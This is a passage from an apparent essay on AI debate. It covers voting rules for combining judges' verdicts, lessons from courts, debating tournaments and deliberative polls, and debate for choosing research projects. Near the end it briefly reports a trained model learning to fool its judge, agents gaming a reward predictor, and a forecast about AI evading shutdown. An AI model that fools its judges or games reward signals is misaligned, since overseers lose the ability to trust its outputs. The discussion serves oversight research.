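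Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to have the model predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on combined ratings from people who had looked for helpful answers and people who had looked for harmless ones. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, a model trained in the standard way preferred the unsafe response 25% of the time. A model that judged each response by the bottom of its predicted range did so 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at recognizing helpful answers. In debate, a wide range could be a signal to report disagreement instead of a verdict.

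An even split may mean that everyone finds the question close, or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. One verdict from each judge can't distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of people in a population. Developers should therefore ask each judge to decide several related debates and record who decided what.

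### Choosing a voting rule

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the rule for combining opinions deliberately, drawing on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several answers and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before the model learns from them. In another, developers predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, then combine the predictions for a sample that represents the population. The second proposal depends on imitating people accurately, which GPT-4o did badly in Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims.

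An explicit rule is easier to examine and criticize, but it doesn't remove the value judgment. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which here are three ways of allocating kidneys.

| Number of judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Waiting time | Urgency | Benefit |
| 4 | Waiting time | Benefit | Urgency |
| 9 | Urgency | Benefit | Waiting time |
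| 4 | Benefit | Waiting time | Urgency |
| 2 | Benefit | Urgency | Waiting time |

The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so benefit wins with 25 points to 24 for urgency and 20 for waiting time. Instant runoff first eliminates benefit, which has the fewest first choices, and waiting time then beats urgency by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, uses the head-to-head results. Waiting time beats urgency 12–11, urgency beats benefit 13–10, and benefit beats waiting time 15–8. These results form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, and urgency wins.

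Such a circle is awkward for debate, which usually compares two answers at a time. If the winner of the first debate then faces the remaining option, the option that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order of the debates chooses the policy.

Self-play would have a problem too, because whichever policy Alice chose, Bob could choose one that beat it. Suppose a randomly chosen judge decides each debate and the arguments don't change anyone's ranking. At equilibrium, each debater would choose at random, picking urgency about 64% of the time, waiting time 27% and benefit 9%. Halpern and colleagues call this a maximal lottery. They report a proof that no rule using only anonymous comparisons offers an appreciably better worst-case guarantee for average welfare. A lottery might suit a chatbot suggesting plots for a novel, but a transplant system needs one policy for every patient.

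Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options always gives a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and compares two options using only people's opinions of those two, it must make one person a dictator. Someone therefore has to decide which property to give up. It would be fairer to decide before anyone knows which kidney policy the choice favors.

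### What to do with a split

The way developers combine verdicts also affects how debaters argue. If the majority decides and Alice is sure of 51 judges out of 101, she has no reason to address the other 50. If her reward is the share of judges who side with her, she has to address the minority's concerns as long as some of those judges are persuadable. Reporting the split is also more honest with users. An official learns more from "60 of 101 judges favoured the law" than from "the law won", but must still decide whether 60 is enough.

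Developers could give some judges more weight than others. Conitzer and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers should treat everyone alike, as elections do. Giving experienced judges more weight makes sense for questions about accident statistics, but for questions about the value of freedom, it would give some people more say over how others live. Weighting by confidence helped panels on the factual questions in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, but on abortion it would mostly give more weight to the people who are hardest to persuade.

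If judges give scores, averaging them gives judges a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two judges give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. The third judge can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The median would be 6 either way, so using it removes that reason to exaggerate, but it also doesn't reflect how strongly the third judge objects.

If a panel talks before it votes, its members' opinions may move close enough to avoid contradictory majorities, but their errors also become less independent. Discussion didn't improve accuracy in the 2026 study. Recording each judge's private verdict before and after the discussion would show whether a consensus came from a few confident speakers.

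Another option is to train a model for each group instead of seeking a single verdict. Halpern and colleagues describe several versions of this idea, which is part of a field called pluralistic alignment. Developers can sort people by demographics or past choices and train a reward model on each group's preferences or, at the extreme, give each person their own model. In a 2025 paper, Halpern and others skipped the sorting and built a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the split in the population. A system can then show users several answers, or give each user the answer that fits their stated values.

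Giving people separate models that share their values works well for questions such as whether it's rude to bite your nails in public, where people can live by different answers, but badly for a helmet law, because there can be only one. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate models could divide people unnecessarily and conflict with each other. Personal models could also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. A debate judge who always shared the user's values would make this worse, since the debaters would learn never to challenge those values.

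Some philosophers would ask judges which kidney policy everyone could reasonably accept, rather than which one is best. They start from Rawls's observation that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality, and argue that building one moral theory into powerful AI systems would impose it on people who disagree with it, even if it were true. They want developers to look for principles that people with different values could all accept, perhaps for different reasons. Human rights are the usual example. One person may support them because life is sacred and another because they reduce suffering. Under this standard, an argument that persuaded only patriots would count for much less.

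People tend to agree most widely on the vaguest principles. Nearly everyone wants a fair policy for allocating donor kidneys, but some think fairness means taking turns and others helping whoever is closest to death. Principles that everyone could accept would probably rule out selling places on the waiting list, but they may not settle whether a patient who has waited five years should come before one who will otherwise die within a month.

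## What courts, competitive debate and deliberative polls show

People have long used opposing arguments to settle questions that depend partly on values. Researchers have studied three such practices that resemble AI debate: courts, debating competitions and deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public spends a few days discussing policy.

| Practice | What it shares with AI debate | Main differences |
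|---|---|---|
| Courts | Opposing advocates, and a judge or jury that picks a winner | Legal standards, precedent, rules of evidence and appeals |
| Competitive debate | Short speeches by skilled opponents who want to win | Judges score skill, and nobody acts on the verdict |
| Deliberative polls | Arguments from both sides, then a private judgment | Participants talk to each other, and nobody wins |

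### Two kinds of court procedure

In an adversary system, two sides present conflicting views of the facts and the law to an impartial and fairly passive decision-maker (Freedman 1998, *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*). In an inquisitorial system, common in continental Europe, the judge directs the inquiry and questions the witnesses. AI debate is adversarial. An inquisitorial alternative would have the judge question an AI system that, unlike the consultant in consultancy, has no side to defend.

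In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedure in laboratory experiments. Their theory separates "cognitive conflicts", about what is true, from "conflicts of interest", about who should get what (discussed in Sevier, 2020). They recommended inquisitorial procedure for cognitive conflicts and adversarial procedure for conflicts of interest. Adversarial procedure, they argued, makes the outcome fairer because it lets people control how their own case is presented.

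This is almost the opposite of the proposal to have AI systems debate the facts and leave the values to people. But Thibaut and Walker favored adversarial procedure because it gives the parties control over how their case is presented, and that reason doesn't apply to most AI debates. A patient waiting for a kidney, for example, would control neither debater. Developers could change this by letting patients' groups instruct the debaters, as clients instruct lawyers. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that people in experiments consistently preferred adversarial procedures, whichever kind their own country used. This suggests that people may accept AI debate, but not that its verdicts would be good.

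Competition also affects what the decision-maker hears. The experiment in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* varied how strongly the evidence favoured one party. Adversarial advocates searched harder when their initial evidence was unfavourable, which made the case look closer than it was. Two AI debaters with equal word limits could also make a one-sided question look balanced.

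Whether adversarial or inquisitorial procedure is better at uncovering facts seems to depend on who knows them. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) found that inquisitorial procedure revealed the truth more often when only one side knew the decisive fact, while adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some clue to it. This favours debate between copies of one model, which usually know the same things. However, the experiments had a hidden fact to discover, and there may be no such fact in a dispute about how to ration kidneys.

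Economic models of adversarial and inquisitorial procedure also disagree. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin found adversarial procedure superior even when the arbitrator knows as much, on average, as the parties. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) found that neither system is always better. In their model, an inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample of evidence. An adversarial court benefits from what the parties know, but it sees and compares only the most favourable evidence from each side.

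### How often judges and juries agree

Researchers who study juries can rarely check whether a verdict was right either, because nobody knows for certain which defendants were guilty. So in the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided cases that juries were deciding. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001. The table counts half of the deadlocked juries as convicting and half as acquitting.

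| | Kalven and Zeisel (3,576 trials) | Eisenberg and colleagues (318 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

Much of the 75% agreement between judges and juries could arise by chance. Both convict most defendants, so they would agree about 61% of the time even if they convicted at the same rates but chose the defendants at random.

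The 25% disagreement rate also puts a ceiling on the average accuracy of judges and juries. If every case has a right verdict, either the judge or the jury is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average accuracy can't exceed 87.5%. It could be much lower, because they watched the same trial and may have made the same mistakes. Researchers could calculate a similar ceiling for two panels that judged the same AI debates, but only if they assumed that each question had one right answer for both panels.

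In most of the disagreements, the judge would have convicted and the jury acquitted. Eisenberg and colleagues asked judges to rate the strength of the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. In cases rated 4, judges would have convicted about 65% of the time and juries convicted about half the time. Eisenberg and colleagues found that the complexity of the evidence and the law explained little of the disagreement, and concluded that judges require less proof to convict than juries do. How much proof to require depends partly on how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Judges and juries may therefore differ in their values, like the two helmet judges.

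Values seem to matter most when the evidence is close. Judge and jury agreed in 86% of cases where the judge thought the evidence for conviction was strong, but in only 70% where the judge thought it was middling. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) discusses Kalven and Zeisel's explanation that close evidence "liberates" juries to act on values outside the law. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jury*, Kalven and Zeisel attributed 34% of disagreements to the facts alone, 21% to values alone and 45% to both. If that is right, factual cruxes and value cruxes will often be mixed together. But Kalven and Zeisel had to rely on judges' opinions of what the jurors were thinking.

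A criminal court also starts with many value questions already settled. Legislators have defined theft, and earlier cases help determine how much force counts as self-defence. Jurors mostly decide whether the defendant's conduct fits the definition. A judge in an AI debate about the voting age has no such definition to apply, so two careful debate judges would probably disagree more often than a trial judge and a jury do.

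Developers could copy this part of the legal system by writing standards for their judges and telling them to follow earlier verdicts in similar cases. That would make verdicts more consistent, but it would also carry early mistakes forward, and the outcome could depend on which question came up first. Appeals and new legislation can correct a bad legal precedent, and AI debate would need something similar.

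### Debaters who come to believe their side

Competitive debaters usually must argue whichever side they are given, and this seems to change what they believe. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments. Organizers randomly assigned sides on motions about subjects such as freedom of movement in the European Union. Teams prepared for 15 minutes, then debated for an hour. Before and after each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely various factual claims were to be true, and offered them money for accurate answers.

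After the 15 minutes of preparation, debaters rated claims that helped their own side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. After an hour of opposing arguments, the gap was still about 5 points, and the small decrease could have been due to chance. Debaters also became more confident that teams on their side would win the same debate in other rooms, and the gap in confidence between the two sides didn't shrink. Offering ten times as much money for accuracy made no clear difference. The gap in factual beliefs was smaller among experienced debaters, but they were just as overconfident about their side.

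The debaters had listened to each other, since they could name more arguments for the other side afterwards. Their political disagreements also shrank. Before the debates, those whose politics matched a motion rated the claims supporting it 4.6 points more probable than other debaters did. Afterwards, the difference was 1.4 points. Many of the debaters had just argued against their own politics. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that a disagreement persists when the debate keeps giving people a reason to defend their side.

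In an experiment by Spamann (2024), law students became biased towards the side they represented within about 40 minutes, and a simple intervention didn't remove the bias. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that an adversarial role distorts both how legal professionals interpret evidence and the judgments they reach.

These findings are about advocates, so they don't show that judges reach worse verdicts. But they suggest that developers shouldn't rely on a debater's own estimate of how strong its case is, even if the debater is trying to be honest. Asking a copy of the model that hasn't been assigned a side wouldn't help if training had changed the model's opinions, for example because it had won more often when arguing for one answer.

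### What a debate victory measures

Tournament judges score how well people argue, and organizers choose motions with reasonable arguments on both sides. The same motion is debated in several rooms, and the proposing side can win in one and lose in another without either panel of judges making a mistake. Similarly, a single AI debate about the voting age may mainly show which debater argued better, which is another reason to repeat debates with the sides swapped.

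In Oxford-style debates, the audience votes before and after the speeches, and under the usual rules the side that gains the most support wins. Suppose 30% of the audience supports lowering the voting age at the start, 50% opposes it and 20% are undecided. At the end, 45% support it, 52% oppose it and 3% are undecided. The supporters win because they gained 15 percentage points and the opponents gained only 2, although most of the audience still opposes the change.

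This rule helps an unpopular side get a fair hearing, but it measures how far opinion moved, not whether it moved in the right direction. A side that starts with 90% support can't gain more than 10 points, however good its arguments are. Audience members can also help their own side by pretending to be undecided in the first vote. Developers who rewarded AI debaters for changing a judge's mind would have the same problems.

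Some evidence suggests that answering the opponent helps debaters win. In 2016, Justine Zhang and colleagues found that the winners of Oxford-style debates tended to pursue their opponents' points during the discussion, while the losers concentrated more on promoting their own. AI debate is supposed to encourage debaters to answer each other in this way. The columnist Tim Harford is more pessimistic. In *How to really change someone's mind* (2022), he compares formal debate to professional wrestling, in which the audience picks a side and enjoys the show, and argues that people change their minds by persuading themselves. If he is right, judges might learn more from questioning the debaters than from listening to speeches.

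### Deliberative polls

Deliberative polls rely on discussion instead of competition. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, probably the largest test of whether such polls reduce political disagreement in the United States. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the country spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals. Experts with opposing views had checked the briefing materials. The voters met in groups of about 13, with moderators trained not to reveal their own opinions, and questioned panels of rival experts. They gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires. A control group of 844 people who did not attend answered almost the same questions.

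Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of the proposals, and their average positions moved closer on 22 of those. The change was statistically significant on 20 of the 26 compared with the control group. Each party's supporters also felt warmer towards the other party, by 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale.

On both refugee admissions and a $15 minimum wage, Republicans and Democrats moved in the same direction, one party further than the other, rather than meeting in the middle. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while the share of Democrats who opposed admitting fewer rose from 58% to 75%. Support for the $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59% among Democrats, and opposition rose from 63% to 71% among Republicans.

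One side may have had better arguments on each of these issues, or the briefings and experts may have favoured it despite the organizers' efforts. The results can't show which, because there are no known correct answers to check them against. Even if the briefings were fair, a more moderate view isn't always a better one. Immediate abolition of slavery was once considered an extreme position, and a discussion that made its supporters more moderate would have made their views worse.

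PolicyEd (2022) reports that participants also eventually went back to their old policy views, although they remained more involved in civic life. A judge's verdict straight after a debate could be equally temporary, which is another reason to ask judges again later.

### Why some groups move further apart

Other experiments have found that discussion makes people more extreme, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls group polarization. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) argues that a group tends to end up with a more extreme version of the view its members already leaned towards. If most members lean one way, they mostly hear arguments for that side. They may also shift their opinions to fit in.

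*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 people from Colorado discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups. Liberals became more liberal on all three subjects, and conservatives became more conservative.

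| | America in One Room | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Members of each group | Politically mixed | Mostly like-minded |
| Source of arguments | Balanced briefings, rival experts and the members | Mainly the members |
| Group decision | None | Groups tried to reach one |
| Effect on political differences | Mostly smaller | Larger |

The mixture of arguments may be the most important difference. Sunstein (2000) accepts this explanation at least in part. He attributed the lack of systematic polarization in Fishkin's earlier groups to their setting, in which participants received materials on each issue. But the two experiments differed in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each feature mattered. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Balanced arguments may therefore need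 discussion to have much effect.

AI debate is more like America in One Room than the Boulder discussions, because it supplies opposing arguments and a judge who decides alone has no group to fit in with. But if both debaters learn to appeal to the judge's patriotism, the judge will hear only patriotic arguments, much as the people in Boulder heard mostly liberal ones. Fishkin and colleagues also think that personal contact helped participants in America in One Room feel warmer towards the other party, whereas the judge in an AI debate never meets anyone who disagrees.

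Sometimes one side's arguments are easier to make. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries and found that discussion raised awards above the amount the median juror had favoured beforehand. The researchers think arguments for a higher award have a rhetorical advantage. Something similar may happen in a debate about the health budget, where it is easier to argue for spending more on a sick child than for keeping to a limit. Giving each side equal time wouldn't correct this advantage.

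AI systems are starting to take over parts of these discussions. Fishkin and colleagues describe an automated moderator for small video groups, which could let far more people take part, and the Habermas Machine drafts statements for groups to revise. Neither system argues for a side. To test AI debate more directly, the organizers of a deliberative poll could let some groups question human experts and others question two AI debaters, then compare how opinions changed and whether the changes lasted.

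### When the debaters are far more able than the judge

In all three practices, the people making the arguments are not much more capable than the people judging them. Lawyers know more law than jurors do, but a trial judge can stop some kinds of misleading argument. Tournament judges are often successful former debaters and may be better at debating than the people they judge. The voters in Dallas knew less than the experts but had a weekend to question them and discuss their answers with others.

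Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that even the best human speakers may be a poor guide to what AI debaters can do. The finding that complex evidence explained little of the disagreement between judges and juries offers limited reassurance, because lawyers simplify their evidence so that jurors can follow it. An AI debater might win by presenting a case that no judge could follow.

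Researchers could study smaller gaps in ability by having champion and novice debaters each argue both sides of the same motions in front of adults and 12-year-olds. If the children's verdicts depended more on the speaker and less on the side than the adults' did, that would suggest that debate becomes less reliable as the gap between debaters and judges grows. The experiment wouldn't show what happens when debaters are better than any human at finding arguments, because adults would struggle to judge those debates too.

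## Debate on research directions and strategic decisions

Decisions about which research to fund, or whether to release a new AI model this year or next, usually have an answer that becomes clear eventually. People can see whether a research project produced a useful tool, and even those with very different values can often agree afterwards that it was a waste of money. Whether to ban small hen cages, by contrast, may have no answer that everyone would accept, even in hindsight.

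But as with the decision about hiring Eve, the answer often comes too late to help, and a funder never learns how a project it rejected would have done.

Much of the relevant knowledge is also hard to put into words. Researchers talk about "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth asking, which surprising results to believe and when to give up on an approach. People acquire it mainly by working on projects, including many that fail. An experienced researcher may feel that a proposal won't work but be unable to say why, much as the nurse senses that a patient isn't ready for bad news.

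### Why these decisions matter more now

AI systems already do much of the work of research, but they are worse at deciding what work to do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Public models can now succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people up to 27 hours. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

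In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Some of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

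The agents went wrong after their first ideas, which closely resembled what the human authors had tried. They rejected those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They also asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

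This result is mildly encouraging for debate, which relies on AI systems finding flaws in each other's work. The critics found flaws, but criticism alone didn't lead the agents to a better plan. The experiment covered only two papers, the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were grading, and stronger models have come out since.

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such a system proposes its own projects, people will need a way to tell whether those projects are good.

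### Choosing between two safety projects

Suppose a foundation has $2 million for one of two AI safety projects. One would build a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. The other would train models so that their written reasoning reveals what determines their answers. Alice argues for the lie detector and Bob for the reasoning project. The table shows some points they might dispute about Alice's project.

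| Point in dispute | What the judge could check | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Did earlier lie detectors work? | Published results, and attempts to repeat them | Whether their failures were fixable |
| Will $2 million be enough? | What similar projects spent | Which projects count as similar |
| Does the basic method work? | A six-week pilot on a small model | Whether the result will hold for larger models |
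| Will the team notice a dead end? | What it did on past projects | Whether it would do the same on a new problem |
| Would a working detector make AI much safer? | Very little before someone uses it | How AI systems are most likely to go wrong |

Debate should help most with the first two points, where one debater can catch the other leaving out a failed replication or an overspent budget. It could also improve the pilots. If each debater designed the test for the other's project, subject to the judge's approval, each would look for the test most likely to expose a real weakness.

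Interpreting a pilot still requires intuition, however. Suppose the judge thinks the detector has a 50% chance of working on future large models. If it will work, the pilot would succeed 80% of the time, and if it won't, the pilot would succeed 40% of the time. A successful pilot then raises the judge's estimate to 67%, and a failed one lowers it to 25%. Everyone can see whether the pilot succeeded, but the 40% comes from somebody's intuition about how often small-model results are misleading. If the true figure is 70%, a success should raise the estimate only to 53%.

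The case for an ambitious project can also depend heavily on small differences in probability estimates. If the detector needs four separate advances and each has a 60% chance, the project has a 13% chance of success. At 70% each, the chance is 24%. Few judges could confidently tell whether an advance is 60% or 70% likely, yet that difference nearly doubles the value of the project. The protocol that Li and colleagues propose would penalize a case this sensitive to small errors. That caution is reasonable, but it could push a funder towards safe, incremental work.

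The debate is most likely to come down to the judge's intuition on the last row of the table. Alice may think the main danger is a model that knowingly deceives people, while Bob worries about models that reason in ways nobody can follow. Both can give reasons, but eventually the judge has to decide which future seems more plausible.

### Knowledge that debaters can't turn into arguments

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving says debate lacks the "pattern matching ability" of machine learning, which can absorb a dataset and simply give a prediction. He warns that without this ability, debate may not be able to compete with other ways of training AI systems.

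He thinks the simplest version of the problem is solvable. Suppose a debater claims that people are 1.6 metres tall on average. In an ordinary debate, the two sides would have to split the world into smaller and smaller regions until they reached individual people. It is quicker to pick one person at random and penalize the debater by the square of the difference between the claimed average and that person's height. The debater then minimizes the expected penalty by stating the true average.

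The same method could work for success rates. Alice might say that 60% of projects like hers produce a usable tool when the true figure is 30%. Someone picks one of those past projects at random and counts it as 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Alice's expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.30. It would have been 0.21 if she had said 30%, so she does better by giving the true figure. But she and Bob still have to agree on which past projects are like hers.

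Irving says the harder version is unresolved. A researcher's feeling that a project will fail doesn't come with a list of past cases to sample from. A debater could defend the feeling by citing the researcher's track record, for example that their hunches were right about 28 of 40 earlier projects. The judge could check that without understanding the hunches, though someone who is right only 55% of the time could also have a record that good over so few projects. The bigger problem is that the judge would then be deferring to an expert, which debate was meant to make unnecessary.

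### Whether anyone can predict which research will work

Research taste may be less reliable than researchers think. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell which of two research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. Ordinary models such as o3 did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers. A model the researchers trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs was right 77% of the time. On pairs about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, while human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing.

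These results cast some doubt on debate. Irving says debate assumes that judging is easier than debating, but the experts couldn't recognize the better idea from a written description. The trained model improved by learning from past outcomes, not from arguments. However, the experts didn't hear anyone argue for either idea, so they might have done better after a debate. Researchers could test this with the same pairs of ideas, since they know which idea in each pair won.

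Two newer papers also suggest that past results matter. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments in nine settings. Giving models knowledge from earlier experiments in a setting raised the correlation between their predicted rankings and the actual ones by 0.27, where a perfect correlation is 1. Across 13 models, this knowledge could help more than switching to a different model or reasoning for longer. Debaters may therefore gain more from a good record of past experiments than from extra time to argue. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on results from public leaderboards matched or beat leading models at forecasting which idea would succeed.

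A research idea can also look better on paper than it proves to be in practice. Chenglei Si and colleagues found that experts rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than human ones. In a 2025 follow-up, they had 43 researchers carry out ideas of both kinds, spending more than 100 hours on each, and asked reviewers to rate the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The ratings of the AI ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, which erased the AI's lead and on several measures reversed it. A debate judge sees only the description of an idea. An opponent might point out that the idea needs data nobody has, but some of the problems in the study probably became clear only when someone tried to do the work.

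Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, comes closest to using debate to choose research. Given a scientific goal, its agents propose hypotheses and compare them in a tournament. They compare the leading hypotheses through simulated debates over several turns, and the winners gain points in a chess-style rating system. On difficult science questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were more often correct. Scientists also tested some of its proposals in the laboratory, including existing drugs that might treat a type of leukaemia, and several looked promising.

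The laboratory results can't show how much the debates contributed. To measure that, scientists would also have to test some low-ranked hypotheses and the top choices of a version that ranked hypotheses without debate. The co-scientist's task is also easier than the foundation's, because a wrong ranking leads only to a failed experiment, and scientists can settle whether a hypothesis is right by testing it in the laboratory.

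### When informed people argue for months

Long debates between people offer some evidence about how well debate resolves strategic questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate risks to humanity. They spent about four months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to persuade each other, with prizes for doing this well. The discussions barely brought the two groups closer. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

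The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. They worked together for about two months to find out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The participants also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close the 20-point gap between the groups by only about 1 percentage point, or 5%, which makes it a far weaker crux than the one in the school-uniform example, where one fact would change both people's minds. The institute traced much of the disagreement to broad differences in outlook, such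 as how quickly the world tends to change. When participants considered a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

These studies give reason to doubt that debate will settle the questions in the last row of the foundation's table, but they don't test this directly. The participants judged their own arguments, and most had firm views before they started. A judge with no settled opinion might move further, though not necessarily in the right direction. AI debaters might also find better cruxes than people did.

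### Substitutes for the missing answers

Developers could use delayed outcomes to train or select judges. But if the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues found, it will double ten times during a three-year project. By the time the foundation learned whether the lie detector worked, the result might apply mainly to models no longer in use.

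The outcome may also be a poor measure of quality. If success means getting a paper into a leading conference, much of it is luck. Kirgis and colleagues describe two occasions when the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

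Funders could learn how rejected projects would have turned out by funding some of them at random, but this would be slow. If 30% of the projects that won debates succeeded, compared with 20% of those that lost, a funder would need about 290 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A national science agency could fund that many, but a small foundation could not. The method also wouldn't help with a decision that a government makes only once.

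For a quicker signal, the foundation could ask forecasters how an expert panel will rate each project in five years, and reward debaters for moving the forecast in the right direction. But it would have to choose forecasters by their accuracy on short-term questions, which may be a poor measure of their long-term judgment. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts from its tournament that had come due. It found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that accuracy had no clear relationship with participants' views on long-term risk. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, while the median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

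Forecasting what a panel will say can also reward conformity. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) is about training models to write proposals that resemble later research, which carries the same risk. A model could do well by predicting research fashions, even though the most valuable proposal might be one that everyone else would overlook.

A third option is to replay past decisions. Debaters would argue over old funding applications, and the judge's verdict would count as right if it matched what happened. This gives quick feedback, but the debaters may remember the outcome from their training data. Developers can avoid this by using decisions too recent for the model to have read about, or unpublished work. On unpublished projects, Wen and colleagues' system was right 63.6% of the time, well below its 77% on the main test. Replays also work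 best where somebody tried both options. Researchers often do this with benchmark methods, but it rarely happens with a $2 million funding decision, and even more rarely with a decision about when to release a powerful model.

Whichever substitute developers choose, a judge trained on it may fail on new kinds of question. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, knowledge from the same setting increased the best improvement found by an automated search by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings increased it by 11.6%. Much of the benefit therefore carried over between settings, but all nine settings involved building or running AI models. A judge trained on benchmark results could learn that projects with quick, measurable gains tend to succeed, and then undervalue a safety project whose main benefit is preventing an accident. Developers could detect some of these failures early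 by holding out an entire field or several recent years from training and testing the judge on them.

Such a test would still be too easy, because its proposals weren't written to persuade that judge. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success* suggests using its predictors to reward AI agents. Agents trained that way would be rewarded for finding proposals that the predictor overrates. A similar incentive led the model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic to learn to fool its judge.

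It may be safer to treat the predictor's output as evidence that the debaters can dispute. Alice could tell the judge that the predictor gives the lie detector a 70% chance of success, and Bob could reply that nothing in its training data resembled a lie detector. The judge could check Bob's claim by looking at the data, then decide how much weight to give the prediction.
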